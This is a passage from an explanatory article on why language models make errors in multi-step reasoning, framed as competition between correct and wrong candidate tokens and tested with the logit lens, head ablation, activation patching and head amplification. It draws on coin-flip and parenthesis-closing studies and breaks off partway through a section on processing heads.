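# Competition between candidate reasoning trajectories inside a language model as an explanation for multi-step inference errors

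## What it means for lines of reasoning to compete inside a model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On a multi-step problem, it usually writes out the steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. It can go wrong partway through even when it handles each kind of step well on its own. One proposed explanation is competition, in which the correct continuation and a wrong one are both present inside the model with nearly equal scores, and some component of the model causes it to produce the wrong one.

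In one kind of reasoning problem, a coin starts heads up and each of fifty people on a list either flips it or leaves it alone. The model works down the list, writing on each line whose turn it is and which side is now up. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, gave problems like this to several small open models and catalogued where the written solutions went wrong. In one of their illustrations, the list begins with Matthew but the model writes "Alexander". This step is easy, since the model only has to copy Matthew's name from the prompt. But if the model then looks up what Alexander did, and Alexander flipped the coin when Matthew had not, every later line will record the wrong side.

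### How a model scores the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. With the normalisation steps left out, as Li and colleagues also leave them out, the update at layer l is

h(l+1) = h(l) + a₁(l) + a₂(l) + … + a_H(l) + m(l)

Each a is the output of one attention head, which copies and transforms information from earlier positions into the current one. The m is the output of a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the coin-flip study, has 784 attention heads. To fetch "Matthew" from the list, a head adds a vector to the stream at the position where the model predicts the next word.

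After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, and gets one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so what matters between two candidates is the difference in their logits, the margin. If "Matthew" and "Alexander" hold practically all the probability and the leader is ahead by m, then

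probability of the leader = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 0.2 gives about 55% against 45%. A margin of 4 gives about 98% against 2%.

The final vector is the sum of every component's output, so the margin is also a sum (normalisation aside), to which each head and each perceptron contributes a positive or negative amount. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures of a component's effect. A component that adds 2 to a logit adds 2 whatever the scores were before, but the resulting gain in probability can be 1 percentage point or 40, depending on those scores.

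Many studies instead report entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the sum of −p ln p over all tokens, measured in nats, and zero means certainty. With only two candidates, entropy is highest when they tie, at ln 2, or about 0.693, and it carries the same information as the margin. Over a full vocabulary, neither value determines the other. High entropy may come from thirty weak candidates, none of them correct, and a reader can't tell this from the entropy alone.

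Sampling temperature changes both the probabilities and the entropy. When a model generates text, the software first divides every logit by a temperature T, so a margin of m becomes m/T, and then draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. For two candidates:

| Margin | Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 57% / 43% | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 55% / 45% | 0.69 |
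| 0.2 | 2 | 52% / 48% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 99.7% / 0.3% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 98% / 2% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% / 12% | 0.37 |

Temperature never changes which candidate leads. When the candidates are nearly tied, it barely affects their chances, but at a margin of 4, raising it from 0.7 to 2 increases the weaker candidate's chance from about 1 in 300 to about 1 in 8. As T approaches zero, the model always writes the leader, which is called greedy decoding. A wrong token in a sampled solution may therefore be the weaker candidate, drawn by chance, rather than the one the model scored highest. In that case, there is no change in the lead to explain.

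### Three meanings of "trajectory"

Researchers often describe the things that compete as trajectories, and the word covers at least three different objects.

- An internal trajectory is the flow of information through the model's components that supports one candidate for the next token. Li and colleagues use the word this way. Two internal trajectories can run at the same moment, some heads carrying "Matthew" towards the output and others "Alexander".
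- A written trajectory is one possible text of the solution, from a given point to the final answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a model that has to name the British head of state. If it first writes that the current year is 2021 it goes on to Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024 it goes on to King Charles. Any one run produces only one of these texts.
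- A hidden-state path is the sequence of the model's internal vectors as it works through a solution. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that this path, and not the visible text, should be the default object of study. Each run traces exactly one such path, so two of them can differ between runs but cannot sit side by side within one.

Evidence about one of these objects is weak evidence about another. If a solution could have continued with either year at the word "2021", then both years had some probability there, but many different arrangements of attention heads could have produced those probabilities. Wang adds that writing more steps also gives the model more rounds of computation, and that on some tasks meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of written steps. An experimenter who lengthens or rewrites a chain of thought may therefore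 be changing the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation at once.

### Coexistence, closeness and causation

The competition hypothesis bundles three claims, and it is possible for any of them to hold without the others.

- Coexistence: at the token where the solution goes wrong, the correct candidate is present in the model.
- Closeness: the margin between the correct candidate and the wrong one is small.
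- Causation: an identifiable component decides which of the two wins.

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so the correct token always coexists with the wrong ones in a trivial sense. Saying that they coexist is informative only if the correct candidate stands out from irrelevant tokens, for instance by ranking among the top few, or if some intervention can bring it out where a comparable intervention would not bring out an arbitrary name. A correct candidate can meet that standard without being close to winning, for example if it trails the top candidate by 4 logits. Two wrong names can also tie with each other when the correct one does not meet the standard.

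Closeness alone explains little beyond why answers are unstable, though it is the part people most readily take for the whole hypothesis. At a margin of 0.2, the model will write one name in 55% of repeated samples and the other in 45%, and a slight disturbance to the scores may reverse their order. The same is true when "Matthew" is ahead. If near-ties were resolved without bias, half would be resolved correctly, and the model would be erratic at these tokens but not reliably wrong. To explain errors, the hypothesis needs something that makes the wrong candidate win more often than chance. It also needs a comparison with steps the model got right, because if their margins were equally small, closeness would not distinguish the failures.

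When candidates are nearly tied, it is also easy to show that a component caused the error. The margin is a sum of contributions, so if a wrong candidate leads by 0.2, removing any one component that contributes at least 0.2 in its favour would eliminate the lead, supposing the others stayed the same. Dozens of heads among several hundred might meet that condition. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about a version of this problem. A measure that records only whether the answer changed can make one contributor among many look like the only one that matters, because it happened to carry the total over the threshold. Showing that removing a head flips a near-tie is therefore a weaker result than showing that the head favours wrong candidates across many errors, and does so more than similar heads.

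Each of the main rival explanations takes aim at a different part of the bundle.

- The model never computed the correct answer, so there was nothing for the wrong one to beat.
- The model was confidently wrong, with the wrong candidate far ahead.
- Small independent errors accumulated over many steps, and no particular mechanism favoured the wrong token at any of them.

The probability of a fully correct solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the correct token leads by 4 logits at each of fifty independent steps, and the model samples at temperature 1, each step is correct 98% of the time but the whole solution is correct only about 40% of the time. At temperature 0.7, the whole solution is correct about 85% of the time. Li and colleagues credit an explanation of this type to 2023 work by Dziri and colleagues. It explains well why accuracy declines with length, but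 it doesn't explain why a given step had the error rate it had, and competition could be part of the reason.

A model can also make errors with high confidence. Li and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B makes mistakes on a task of joining the last letters of words, the entropy at the wrong token averages 0.000 nats, which rules out a near-tie in the final scores. The correct candidate might still have coexisted with the wrong one at an earlier layer and lost heavily.

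### Four ways to test the claims

The logit lens is the usual test for coexistence. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer, or the output of a single head, by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final vector. This ranks the whole vocabulary at that depth, so one can see at which layer "Matthew" and "Alexander" each become prominent.

The logit lens is weakest in the early layers, where vectors are not yet in the form that the unembedding matrix expects. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate the top early readings, most likely because the vast majority of tokens fall in that group. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens biased towards certain tokens almost to the end of the network. It introduced the tuned lens, which uses a trained correction for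 each layer to make the reading match the model's eventual output. But this can make a losing candidate harder to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Claude models, reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output and miss the unspoken intermediate steps. The study proposes a correction based on a vector's average effect on later output, though it still found the plain logit lens quite useful in practice.

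As *PatchLens* (2026) points out, even a clean reading shows only what information a vector contains, not what the model uses. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and later layers may depend on information that never appears as a top token. Finding "Matthew" near the top therefore supports coexistence but is not evidence of causation.

Knockout tests causation directly. The experimenter sets one head's output to zero, runs the model again and compares the probabilities. If the probability of "Alexander" falls and that of "Matthew" rises, the head was favoring the wrong candidate in that context.

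Zeroing an attention head can remove more than its contribution to the current problem, because the head may write much the same vector on every input and later layers may have come to rely on that constant part. The model is then in a state that may never occur in normal operation. Mean ablation lowers this risk by replacing the head's output with its average over a dataset, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zeroing but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. The effect of this choice seems to vary. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems, and performance fell by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with the mean. Ablating five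 random heads lowered it by about 6%, with a spread nearly as large as the effect.

The random-head comparison is especially important for errors, because the wrong candidate usually has the high score when a model is wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda note that any damage that pushes the model towards scoring the candidates equally will lower that score and so appear to help the correct answer. They advise looking at each candidate's own probability as well as the difference. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds controls matched by layer and a test on held-out data. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, five heads passed both checks, but their effect was not reliably specific to the task under study. The paper also describes an easy programming mistake, which is to zero part of the attention block's output after the block has mixed its heads together, because this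 does not remove any single head.

Knockouts can also understate a head's role. Some models have backup heads that become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another run instead of with zero. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one vector with its saved counterpart, and measures the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". Repeating this over layers and components locates the part of the model that carries information about the landmark. Because the two prompts share their language and sentence form, patching preserves that information, which setting the vector to zero cannot do.

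Copying a vector from a successful run into a failed one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other. If either of two heads can supply "Matthew" alone, corrupting one leaves the answer intact. Repairing only one does not restore the answer if the model needs both.

Patching can also test steps that a model doesn't write out. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* swapped the internal direction for "spider" with that for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across fifty two-step questions, the expected new answer ranked first after such swaps in 54% to 70% of trials, depending on the model. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) used a related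 method to repair errors. On questions that join two facts, moving internal vectors between passes raised accuracy from about 20% with ordinary generation to 50%. In the repaired cases, at least, the model had usable parts of the answer but had failed to combine them.

A patched vector may still be one that the model would never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one point on the rim with the second coordinate of another can yield a point outside the disc, at distance r√2 from the centre. The paper distinguishes harmless departures, which later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways the model does not normally use, so that an intervention gives the expected answer for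 the wrong reason.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four models, inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which interventions succeeded through them. Distance from the natural vectors, the obvious warning sign, was a poor guide. On a pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the false successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models the problem looked rare, with at most 0.8% of successful interventions relying on detectable unusual activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% in one demanding case, an automated search that had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. Simple patches between natural runs are probably safer than optimised ones, though Liu and Chen's detector is unreliable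 when every unit stays within its normal range.

In resampling, the experimenter cuts a written solution at some token, lets the model continue from there many times without altering its internals, and counts the final answers. Bigelow and colleagues also substitute other probable tokens at the cut and weight the results by the model's probabilities, which gives a distribution over final answers at each position in the text. A sudden shift in that distribution marks a word on which the answer depends. The final tokens don't show where these shifts occur, because the preceding text largely determines them. For example, once a model has written that the year is 2021, it can name Queen Elizabeth with near-total confidence.

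In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to support causal claims, because the model defines a distribution over many. They also found that in decision-making tasks, inserting artificial edits into the text had small and unstable effects compared with choosing among continuations the model produced itself. Resampling takes a lot of compute, and it locates the turning point in the text but doesn't identify the components that cause it. It can also miss that two candidates coexist. If a correct candidate is strongly present in the middle layers but loses by 8 logits at the output, its odds at temperature 1 are about 1 in 3,000, so it will most likely not appear in a few hundred continuations.

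## Errors in closing parentheses: reliable components outweighed by unreliable ones

Competition is easiest to study when the model has to predict only one token and the experimenter knows the correct candidate and its rivals in advance. Early studies of this kind examined competition between something a model had learned in training and something in its prompt.

### A stored fact against a false statement

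Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts that begin with "Redefine:", state a falsehood, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then repeat the sentence up to its last word. The model can complete the sentence by copying "Google" from the prompt or by recalling "Apple". GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, scored the copied word above the correct one in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

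In GPT-2 small, the logits of both candidates rose together through the layers, from below 1 to around 15, and the copied word began to pull ahead after the fifth layer. Several heads in the later layers favoured the copied word. Two heads near the end of the network favoured the fact and supplied about 70% of the contributions on that side. They attended to the copied word, "Google", in the prompt and lowered its score, but barely raised the score of the fact, "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight these two heads gave to the copied word by five, the fact won in 50% of prompts instead of 4%.

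Two replications in 2025 confirmed the main pattern and narrowed its interpretation. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) checked whether GPT-2 small would give the fact when the prompt contained no false statement. According to the original paper, all 10,000 cases met this condition, but the fact was the top prediction in only 5,179. With properly filtered prompts, the same change to the two heads still raised the fact's share from 5% to 46%. On Llama 3.1 8B, comparable changes raised it only from 15% to 22%.

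Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts revealed the answer in the subject's name, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does. With the two heads boosted tenfold, the factual answer beat the false one on 71% of those prompts and 23% of the others. When the false statements were replaced with true ones, boosting the heads made GPT-2 less accurate. The heads therefore suppress copying in general, which helps the fact only when the text to be copied is false. Boosting random heads in the same layers by moderate amounts had little effect, so the result does depend on which heads are boosted.

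It's also debatable whether "Google" is an error at all, since the prompt asks for a redefinition.

### Seven models and four tokens

The task of closing parentheses in computer code has one right answer. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a short comment followed by an unfinished line such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. Every model has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it has to choose among `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`. For each count, the researchers made 350 prompts for analysis, 150 for tuning and 150 for testing. Within each count, the prompts differed only in the three-digit number.

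All the models were at or near 100% when the line needed one or two parentheses. On three and four they varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy, three needed | Accuracy, four needed | Attention heads | Heads accurate on one count | Heads accurate on two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 144 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 384 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 720 | 18 | 4 |
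| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 1,024 | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 1,024 | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 1,024 | 23 | 4 |

The last two columns are based on each component's own prediction. Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention head's output separately, at the last position of the prompt. They marked a head correct on a prompt if the correct token scored at least as high as each of the other three. They did the same for each neuron in the multilayer perceptrons. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. CodeLlama-7b has 131,072 neurons, so the researchers first discarded those whose fixed vector had no parenthesis token among its 50 highest or 50 lowest scores.

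A component counts as "accurate" on a sub-task if it is correct on at least 70% of the prompts. Rai and colleagues call a component sound if it is accurate on more than one sub-task and treat the rest as faulty. Requiring more than one sub-task rules out a head that favours `))))` regardless of the prompt, which scores 100% when the line needs four parentheses and 0% otherwise, without counting anything.

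The test for "faulty" heads depends only on the order of four logits, not their size, so the label covers both heads that strongly promote a wrong token and heads that add almost nothing to any of the four.

Sound components were rare. CodeLlama-7b had 7 sound heads out of 1,024 and 6 sound neurons. One of its heads, in the second-to-last layer, was almost 100% accurate on all four counts, while the full model averaged 96%. This is the study's clearest evidence that a model can contain a more accurate answer than the one it outputs. The head attended mainly to the name of the first function whose parenthesis was still open.

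### How small contributions add up to a wrong order

Rai and colleagues also recorded which tokens each component promotes. They count a token as promoted if its logit is at least half of the highest logit in the component's output. A few components promoted the correct token in most of the cases where it was needed, but none promoted a token only when it was correct. The components typically promoted several parenthesis tokens at once, which Rai and colleagues call noisy promotion.

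One neuron in CodeLlama-7b shows why this happens. Its fixed vector ranks `)` near the bottom and both `)))` and `))))` near the top. The neuron therefore raises the score of `)` when the input makes its multiplier negative, and the scores of both `)))` and `))))` when the multiplier is positive. This can help the model tell one parenthesis from four, but whenever the neuron raises the score for four, it also raises the score for three.

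Suppose the line needs `)))` and the main rival is `))`. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

| Component | Adds to `)))` | Adds to `))` | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reliable head | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Each of twenty unreliable components | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Total | 18.0 | 18.5 | −0.5 |

Every component raises the correct token's score, and the component with the largest effect on the margin favors the correct token. The wrong token still leads by 0.5, so the model makes the error every time under greedy decoding. Removing any one unreliable component would only shrink that lead to 0.4, so no single one accounts for the error. But multiplying the reliable head's output by 1.5 raises its effect on the margin to 2.25, which puts the correct token ahead by 0.25.

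*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) described how several mechanisms in factual recall, each insufficient alone, add up to the right answer. Rai and colleagues apply the same additive account to errors. Across their models, the number of reliable heads does not predict accuracy well. GPT-2 XL has as many as GPT-2 Large but gets 0% on the three-parenthesis task, where GPT-2 Large gets 88%. This would be expected if the combined contribution of all components determines the output.

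The sum is only an approximation because a real model rescales the final vector before computing the logits. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) divides every component's output by the same final scale, so the contributions do add up to the logit. But when an experimenter changes a component, the scale changes too. In an unmodified GPT-2 model, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that contributions calculated this way differed from the heads' true direct effects by about half, on average.

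Direct contributions also omit a component's effects through later components. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that a later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and that a perceptron can turn an apparently irrelevant output into a useful one. This omission tends to overstate the importance of late layers. In a model that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined, the later half of the network received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing its top 16 components changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. The method may therefore partly explain why the heads that Rai and colleagues found most reliable tend to be in deep layers.

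### Amplifying the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues' steering method, RASteer, ranks components and then increases the influence of the best ones:

1. Group the components by the number of sub-tasks on which they are at least 70% accurate, with the largest number first.
2. Within each group, sort them by how well they promote the right tokens. The best-performing measure was the F1 score, which combines how often a component promotes the correct token when it should and how often the tokens it promotes are correct.
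3. Take the top components from the list, for instance the first 10 or 60.
4. Multiply each one's output by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 2.0 before adding it to the residual stream. The researchers chose the factor for each model on the tuning prompts.

The method amplifies the same heads on every prompt and at every token position, so it doesn't require knowing how many parentheses a line needs.

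Amplifying the top ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to around 100% on both three and four closing parentheses, though five heads were enough for three. Llama2-7b went from 1% to around 100% on four. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on every count, except GPT-2 Small on four. Rai and colleagues couldn't explain this exception, since GPT-2 Medium responded well despite having no more heads that were accurate on four. Amplifying neurons alone improved accuracy much less, and amplifying 60 of them had no effect on GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three.

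To check for side effects, the researchers ran HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with 20 heads amplified. Llama2-7b improved from 11.58% to 17.07%, solving nine more problems. CodeLlama-7b solved one fewer and Pythia-6.9b one more. With up to 60 heads amplified, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b declined by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. So the method does no serious damage to general coding ability in these models, although at these scores the test could easily miss a small loss.

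Rai and colleagues also amplified 30 heads in tests of arithmetic with two numbers. Pythia-6.9b improved most, from 14.41% to 34.66% on multiplication and from 19.91% to 34.75% on division. Llama3-8b gained 6 points on multiplication and 2 or less on the other operations. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction, which could mean that it never computed the answer or that the heads were poorly chosen.

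### What the repair says about the cause

The evidence for coexistence is good. The correct token ranked among the top four in specific heads, and modest amplification led models to produce it when they otherwise never had. An earlier paper from the same group, *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025), complicates this by showing that a head can carry the information needed for the answer without favouring the answer. It reports heads in CodeLlama-7b that precisely track how many parentheses are already closed but don't always promote the number still missing.

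The claim that sound mechanisms were present but overshadowed is harder to defend for some of the models. Llama2-7b has two sound heads, and neither is accurate when the line needs four parentheses. The same is true of GPT-2 Medium. Yet RASteer repaired both models on those lines. The repair must have come from lower-ranked heads that are accurate on only one count, or from effects on later layers. Some of those lower-ranked heads may favour `))))` on most inputs.

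The experiments show that strengthening certain heads is enough to correct the output, but not that the faulty components caused the error, because RASteer never weakens or removes any of them. It even strengthens some, since no model has more than seven sound heads and the method usually amplifies between 10 and 60. In the worked sum, the wrong token scores higher because the twenty unreliable components contribute −2.0, or equally because the reliable head contributes only 1.5. Amplifying the head can't distinguish between these descriptions. Removing the unreliable components would be a more direct test.

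Different sets of heads can raise accuracy, but the choice still matters. Rai and colleagues compared their ranking of heads with one based on activation patching, which includes heads that act only through later components. The patching-based ranking worked about as well in models with more than a billion parameters but failed in the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, ten well-chosen heads gave about 100% accuracy on four parentheses, but adding five heads that the patching method had found at earlier token positions cut this to 4%. In Pythia-6.9b, two sets of four heads with no heads in common each raised accuracy from 83% to about 100%, so no single head or small set of heads decides the outcome in that model.

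Rai and colleagues report accuracies and not final margins, so closeness is an open question. Their method gives a rough bound. If the wrong token leads by D, and the amplified heads together contribute S to the margin in favour of the correct one, multiplying their output by α changes the margin to

−D + (α − 1)S

The largest factor is 2, so, considering only direct effects, a successful repair requires D to be smaller than S. Neither this condition nor the jump from 0% to 100% shows how large the lead was, and it could have been 0.3 or 10. The prompts within a sub-task differ only in a three-digit number, so their margins are probably similar, and a small change could move nearly all of them across zero together. Rai and colleagues warn that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit.

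### From one token to a solution of many steps

A model counts open parentheses internally, without writing down any steps, and then produces one token. A written solution is a long series of token choices. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studies single-token errors within written solutions. Asked for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, Qwen2.5-72B wrote a minus where the method required a plus, did the remaining arithmetic correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83. The researchers collected similar sign errors in determinants and integration by parts from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They then replayed each solution and examined the model at the point where it chose the wrong sign.

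Adding up the components' contributions also explains sign errors in Qwen2.5-72B. Two late layers push towards a minus whichever sign is correct. A layer between them opposes this, most strongly when the model goes on to write a plus, and the model errs when that opposition is too weak. The contributors are mainly perceptron layers. Switching off any single attention head tested changed the margin by at most 0.46 logits.

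In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, however, the wrong sign in determinants led the correct one by a median of 17.8 logits, which puts the odds of the correct sign at about 1 in 54 million at temperature 1. Neutralising the fifteen layers that contributed most reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits. Many components can therefore combine to rank a wrong answer above the correct one even when the two are not close.

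Agarwal and colleagues also tried subtracting the internal direction that favours a minus. On new cases, this flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs, depending on the model and the task, with Phi-4 the most resistant. In Llama-3.3-70B's determinants, it flipped 35% of the wrong minus signs and 95% of the correct ones. The direction represents "minus" but not whether a minus is correct. RASteer did less damage to correct output, leaving the one- and two-parenthesis lines intact while repairing the others.

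In the closing-parentheses task, the same four candidates compete every time, so the researchers could rank the heads in advance. In a long solution, the correct token may be a name at one step and a number at the next, and a head that helps at one step may hurt at another. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favours the prompt's false statement when the answer is a place, but the stored fact when the answer is a language. Li and colleagues report heads that favour wrong tokens in long step-by-step problems, but the parentheses experiments can't show whether the same heads would do so from one step to the next.

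## Long step-by-step problems: attention heads that favour the wrong token

Li and colleagues make the fullest case for competition in step-by-step reasoning in their coin-flip study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They looked at problems that require the same method but more steps than a model usually handles. For example, a model that can follow ten coin flips has every skill it needs to follow fifty, but it is less accurate on fifty.

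They attribute the errors to competition between reasoning trajectories at certain critical tokens, where a few attention heads favour the wrong candidate. They suggest that additional steps intensify this competition.

### Seven tasks and their typical errors

Li and colleagues generated problems of seven kinds. A fixed procedure solves each kind step by step, so they could lengthen a problem without requiring a new skill. The results here are for Qwen2.5-7B:

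| Task | What the model does at each step | Size | Accuracy | Main errors | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Copies a name and an action, updates the side | 50 flips | 46.2% | Wrong name | 78.6% |
| Multiplication | Multiplies a 3-digit number by one digit of the other, shifts the result | 6 digits | 40.0% | Wrong digit, wrong shift | 96.3% |
| Last letters | Appends the last letter of a word to a string | 10 words | 2.0% | Letters joined wrongly | 52.1% |
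| Folder depth | Follows Python code through a list of folder moves | 30 moves | 53.0% | Wrong move, wrong arithmetic | 56.4% |
| Adding and subtracting | Applies the next number to a running total | 50 numbers | 41.0% | Plus and minus confused | 76.3% |
| Counting objects | Adds the next quantity to a running total | 30 entries | 52.0% | Wrong person's name | 96.2% |
| Homework times | Checks whether a given time falls within a student's session | 20 students | 1.5% | Wrong time copied, condition misjudged | 100% |

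The other main models were Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B in its ordinary mode, without the long deliberation and backtracking it can also produce. Each prompt contained worked examples in a fixed layout, based on how the models most often solved such problems unaided. The fixed layout makes it easy to find the token where a solution departs from the correct one.

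For each task they listed between five and nine possible errors. A coin-flip solution can start from the wrong side, name the wrong person, give the wrong action, misstate the current side or update it wrongly. It can also have too few or too many steps, or copy the wrong side into the conclusion. They focused on the first error in each solution, since later ones may result from it. An error type counts as a main one if it makes up at least 30% of a model's failures on the task.

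Most of the main errors are failures to find the right item in the prompt, and only a few are failures of arithmetic or logic. In the fifty-flip problems, wrong names accounted for 78.6% of the failures, so about 42% of all solutions failed because of a wrong name. Li and colleagues think this concentration probably reflects a single underlying mechanism. It could also mean that names are harder to get right, because the model must pick each name from a long list but has only two actions to choose from.

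Llama-3-8B fails differently on coin-flip problems. It solved 71.0% of them, and in 72.4% of its failures the main error was in the conclusion, where it copied the wrong side after working through the list.

With the sampling settings used for Qwen2.5-7B, unlucky draws can explain only errors at near-ties. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold 80% of the probability. If one token holds 80% alone, no other token can be drawn. With two candidates at that temperature, this happens once the gap between their scores exceeds about 1 logit, so an error at a larger gap means that the wrong token had the higher score.

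The settings for Qwen2.5-7B also include a small repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. If two names are both in the text, the penalty does not change which one scores higher. But it could favour a name that is not in the text over one that is, which matters because the task consists largely of copying.

### Heads that write the answer

Li and colleagues describe a circuit made of four kinds of attention head:

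- Basic heads, in the early layers, extract information that every prediction needs.
- Correct processing heads, in the early and middle layers, build up support for the correct token.
- Erroneous processing heads, in much the same layers, build up support for the wrong one.
- Answer-writing heads, in the middle and late layers, collect this information and add the candidates to the residual stream at the position where the model predicts the next token.

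To find them, the researchers took ten correct and ten wrong predictions of the same kind, for instance at the point where the model is about to write a name. They located answer-writing heads with a score based on the logit lens:

score of head a = [P(t) − P₋ₐ(t)] / P(t)

Here t is the token the model went on to write. P(t) is the probability that the logit lens assigns to t just after the heads of one layer add their outputs to the residual stream, and P₋ₐ(t) is the same probability without head a's output. If P("Alexander") is 10% with the head and 2% without it, the head's score is 0.8, about the same as the strongest heads in Qwen2.5-7B. Dividing by P(t) makes layers comparable, because these probabilities are tiny in the early layers and rise sharply in the last few.

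Six of the ten highest-scoring heads for correct names were also among the ten highest-scoring for wrong names. Two random sets of ten out of 784 heads would share 0.13 heads on average. The overlap suggests that the model uses many of the same heads to write a name whether or not the name is right, and that the error originates earlier.

The logit lens also gives the best evidence that the wrong name and the correct name coexist inside the model. In the failed cases, both rose from an average rank worse than 10,000th to the top ten between layers 20 and 26 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. In two of the writing heads, the wrong name had an average rank of 2.47 and the correct name 4.33.

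An average rank of 4.33 in the whole vocabulary places the correct name far above irrelevant words, but it's less clear that the name stands out from the others in the list. If a head promoted ten names equally, the correct one would have an average rank of 5.5 even though the head hadn't identified it. Li and colleagues also tested random tokens, for which no head scored above about 0.06, but they drew these from the entire vocabulary. The comparison therefore shows that the heads promote plausible tokens, but not that they single out the correct name. Comparing its rank with the ranks of the other names in the list would settle this.

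The overlap between the two sets of writing heads also depends on how the researchers chose their score. They tried three alternatives on the same data:

- the probability of the token when the logit lens reads the head's output alone
- the logit of the token in the same reading
- their own score without the division by P(t).

The two scores based on probability picked heads almost entirely from the last two or three layers, and the logit score picked heads mainly from the first. Li and colleagues preferred their own score partly because it picked heads in layers 20 to 26, where the logit lens shows both names rising, and partly because its picks agreed best between correct and wrong predictions. Since that agreement was a reason for choosing the score, the six shared heads out of ten are weaker evidence than they seem. The match with the expected layers isn't independent confirmation either,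 because both the score and the expectation come from the logit lens.

Their argument for the division is sensible in itself, and they acknowledge that the lens can misread intermediate vectors. Their score also covers only what a head adds directly within its own layer, so it would miss heads like the late ones Agarwal and colleagues found in a Gemma model while studying sign errors. Those heads contribute nothing directly to the margin, but removing them still changes it because they act through later perceptrons.

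### Heads that process the information

Processing heads influence the answer indirectly and can act at any position in the text, so Li and colleagues knocked out each head at every position and measured the change in the final probability of the token that the model had originally chosen:

effect of head a on token t = p(t) − p(t | a = 0)

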